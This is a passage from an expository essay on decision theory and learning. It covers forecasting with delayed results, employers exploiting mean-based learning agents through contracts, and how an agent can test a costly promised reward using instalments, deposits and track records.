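None of these theorems covers an agent that chooses between X and Y. Such an agent weighs probabilities by what is at stake, so even a small remaining chance that the message is true may sway its choice if the promised reward lasts long enough. Matolcsi was unsure whether an agent that maximised expected reward under a simplicity prior would learn to always play X. We would have to remove the traps from the prior before we could ask that question.

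### When results arrive late

The agent in the Morse-code example learns that one promise has failed before it has to judge the next. Often, though, an agent has to make many decisions before it learns the result of the first. Suppose the result of a decision on turn t arrives on turn 10t. On turn 1,000, the agent knows the results of its first 100 decisions and is still waiting for the other 900. To learn from each result before deciding again, it can decide only on turns 1, 10, 100 and so on, but then it sees just six results in a life of a million turns.

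Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study forecasters in this position. They are motivated by the problem of using the results of small computations to predict the results of ones too large to run. In their central example, predictions come in blocks, and one toss of a fair coin decides every outcome in a block. The first block has one prediction, the second ten, the third 100, and so on. The forecaster has to make every prediction in a block before it learns how that block's coin landed.

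Under squared-error loss, the best forecast is always 50%, which loses 1/4 per prediction. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty loses 0 when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails, an average of 1/2. But the last block is about nine times as long as all the earlier ones together. After four coins and 1,111 predictions, the good forecaster has lost about 278. If the fourth coin landed heads, the gambler has lost at most 111, even if the first three landed tails. The good forecaster's regret is then at least 15% of the number of predictions.

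If we add a second gambler who always predicts tails, no forecaster's average regret can go to zero. Whichever way each coin lands, one of the gamblers wins a block that outweighs everything before it. To match both gamblers, a forecaster would have to favor the correct side on every coin, which nobody can do with fair coins.

Giving less weight to later predictions would fix this example, but the weights have to match the delays, and the same weights fail if the blocks grow faster. Garrabrant and colleagues compare two forecasters only on a sparse series of predictions, each made after the result of the previous one is known, so each coin counts at most once. Their algorithm, EvOp, scores every pair of forecasters on predictions where the two clearly disagree, and follows the forecaster whose worst score against any rival is best. If one of the forecasters is optimal on some subsequence,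 and the results it predicts all eventually arrive, EvOp's loss on that subsequence converges to that forecaster's loss.

Convergence can take an extremely long time. In the coin example, a million predictions yield only about six usable results, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their bounds on the time to converge as very weak. EvOp also needs an optimal forecaster in its list, not just a good one.

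Under this method, an agent judging offers that pay only after a long wait should probably count finished, independent deals instead of turns. A thousand turns spent waiting for one promise count as a single piece of evidence, and so do a thousand promises that all depend on the same event.

### Good pay first, then nothing

An offer can also put the reward first. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer who hires a learning agent for T turns and can change the pay at any time. In the paper's example, the agent can choose among three levels of effort.

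| Effort | Cost to the agent per turn | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Some | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

Each success is worth 1 to the employer, who pays the agent a share of it. If the share never changes, the employer can make a profit of at most 1/3 per turn. A share of either 1/3 or 2/3 achieves this.

Suppose the employer pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first half and nothing for the second. The agent is *mean-based*, meaning that it nearly always picks an action that would have earned close to the highest total payoff so far if played from the start. Many standard learning algorithms behave this way. In the first half, the agent makes full effort and earns about T/12. Some effort would have earned about the same. When the pay stops, full effort falls behind quickly because it costs more, so the agent switches to some effort. The total payoff for that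 action stays above zero until the very end, so the agent keeps working unpaid for the rest of its lifetime.

With T = 1,000, the agent earns about 83 in the first half and loses it all in the second. The employer gets about 417, compared with 333 from the best fixed share. The agent has almost no regret against any single action, because no fixed level of effort would have earned more than about zero. An agent that quit when the pay stopped would have kept the 83.

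A stricter standard, *swap regret*, reveals the mistake. It measures how much the agent could have gained by replacing one of its actions with another on every turn when it played that action. Here, replacing "some effort" with "none" would have saved the agent 83. Guruganesh and colleagues note that if the agent's swap regret per turn shrinks toward zero, an employer gains nothing by changing the contract over time. But meeting the stricter standard isn't always better for the agent. In some of their examples, both sides earn more when the employer exploits a mean-based agent than they would under the best fixed contract.

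The employer's plan depends on knowing T. If the work ends earlier than expected, the employer has paid the high wage for too long. If it continues, the agent uses up its good record and stops working. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that, to stay ahead of the best fixed contract, the employer has to keep lowering the average pay so far, which can't fall below zero. In the example above, their bound implies that no plan can stay 10% ahead at every possible end date if the latest is more than about 148 times the earliest. For a lead of 25%, the full gain when T is known, the limit is about 7.4 times. A small lead remains possible for any finite range.

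Someone making the stove offer can also get less out of it if they are unsure of T, so an agent that expects such offers has reason to keep its lifetime secret. An agent that gives the claim a probability of 40%, with G = 3, accepts a wait of at most 55% of its lifetime. Someone who knows that T is 2,000 can get it to burn itself about 1,090 times. If they know only that T is between 500 and 2,000, and want to be sure that the agent accepts, they can ask for no more than 272 touches, which is under 14% of the agent's life if T is in fact 2,000.

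### Terms that make an offer testable

The stove offer is hard to judge because all the burns come before any of the gold. If there is someone to negotiate with, the agent can ask for different terms, and the most useful change is to receive the gold in instalments. With T = 1,000 and G = 3, the original offer is 500 burns followed by 500 turns of gold. The agent could instead ask for ten rounds, each with 50 burns followed by 50 turns of gold. If the other side keeps its word, the agent's total is still 1,000. If there is no gold, the agent finds out on touch 51 and stops.

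The agent should then accept if 1,000p is greater than 51(1−p), which means p is above about 5%. The next table compares this plan with a finer one and with a deposit of 400, which the agent keeps if the gold doesn't appear.

| Terms | Most the agent can lose | Lowest p worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 500 burns, then gold | 501 | 33% |
| Ten rounds of 50 burns and 50 turns of gold | 51 | 4.9% |
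| 25 rounds of 20 burns and 20 turns of gold | 21 | 2.1% |
| 500 burns, then gold, with a deposit of 400 | 101 | 9.2% |

If the number of rounds stays at ten, each set of burns takes 5% of the agent's life, however long it lives. For testing to take up a negligible part of that life, each round must take a smaller share as the life gets longer. If the agent lives for a million turns and each round has 1,000 burns, it risks only 0.1% of its life per round.

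Instalments protect an agent only if it stops at the first missed payment. Suppose the other side pays for five rounds, which brings the agent's total to 500, and then stops paying. An agent that quits after the first touch that should have given gold but didn't ends with 449. An agent that continues as long as its running total is positive burns itself on all the remaining 500 turns and ends with nothing, like the agent that worked unpaid.

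A short trial helps only if its result depends on whether the claim is true. If a stove needs 500 touches, the first hundred provide no evidence about the claim, but they lower the probability of gold needed to make continuing worthwhile. An agent with p = 30% should refuse the full offer, which is worth −51 to it on average. If it agrees to a "trial" of 100 touches anyway, it should then continue through the remaining 400, because continuing is now worth about +49, but it should have refused the trial. A useful trial would be a smaller version of the whole deal, such as another stove that the same person says will give gold after ten touches.

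Some honest offers can't come in instalments because the reward takes half a lifetime to produce, but a deposit still works. An agent with p = 10% should ask for a deposit of at least 390 to cover its possible loss of 501. With discounting, a deposit received only at half a lifetime has to be about 1.65 times as large as one paid at the start. The deposit is also evidence, since someone who knows the claim is false expects to lose it and will agree only if the agent's burns are worth more to them than the deposit. But the agent has to trust whoever holds the money.

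The last option is to look at how the same person has treated others. Suppose an agent starts with p = 10% and holds this belief as firmly as if it had seen one promise kept out of ten. If the person has honoured all four of their finished deals with other agents, p rises to 5/14, or 36%, which is enough to accept the original offer at G = 3. The deals have to be independent and of similar size. Someone who plans to cheat once, on a large deal, can honour many small ones first and still come out ahead.
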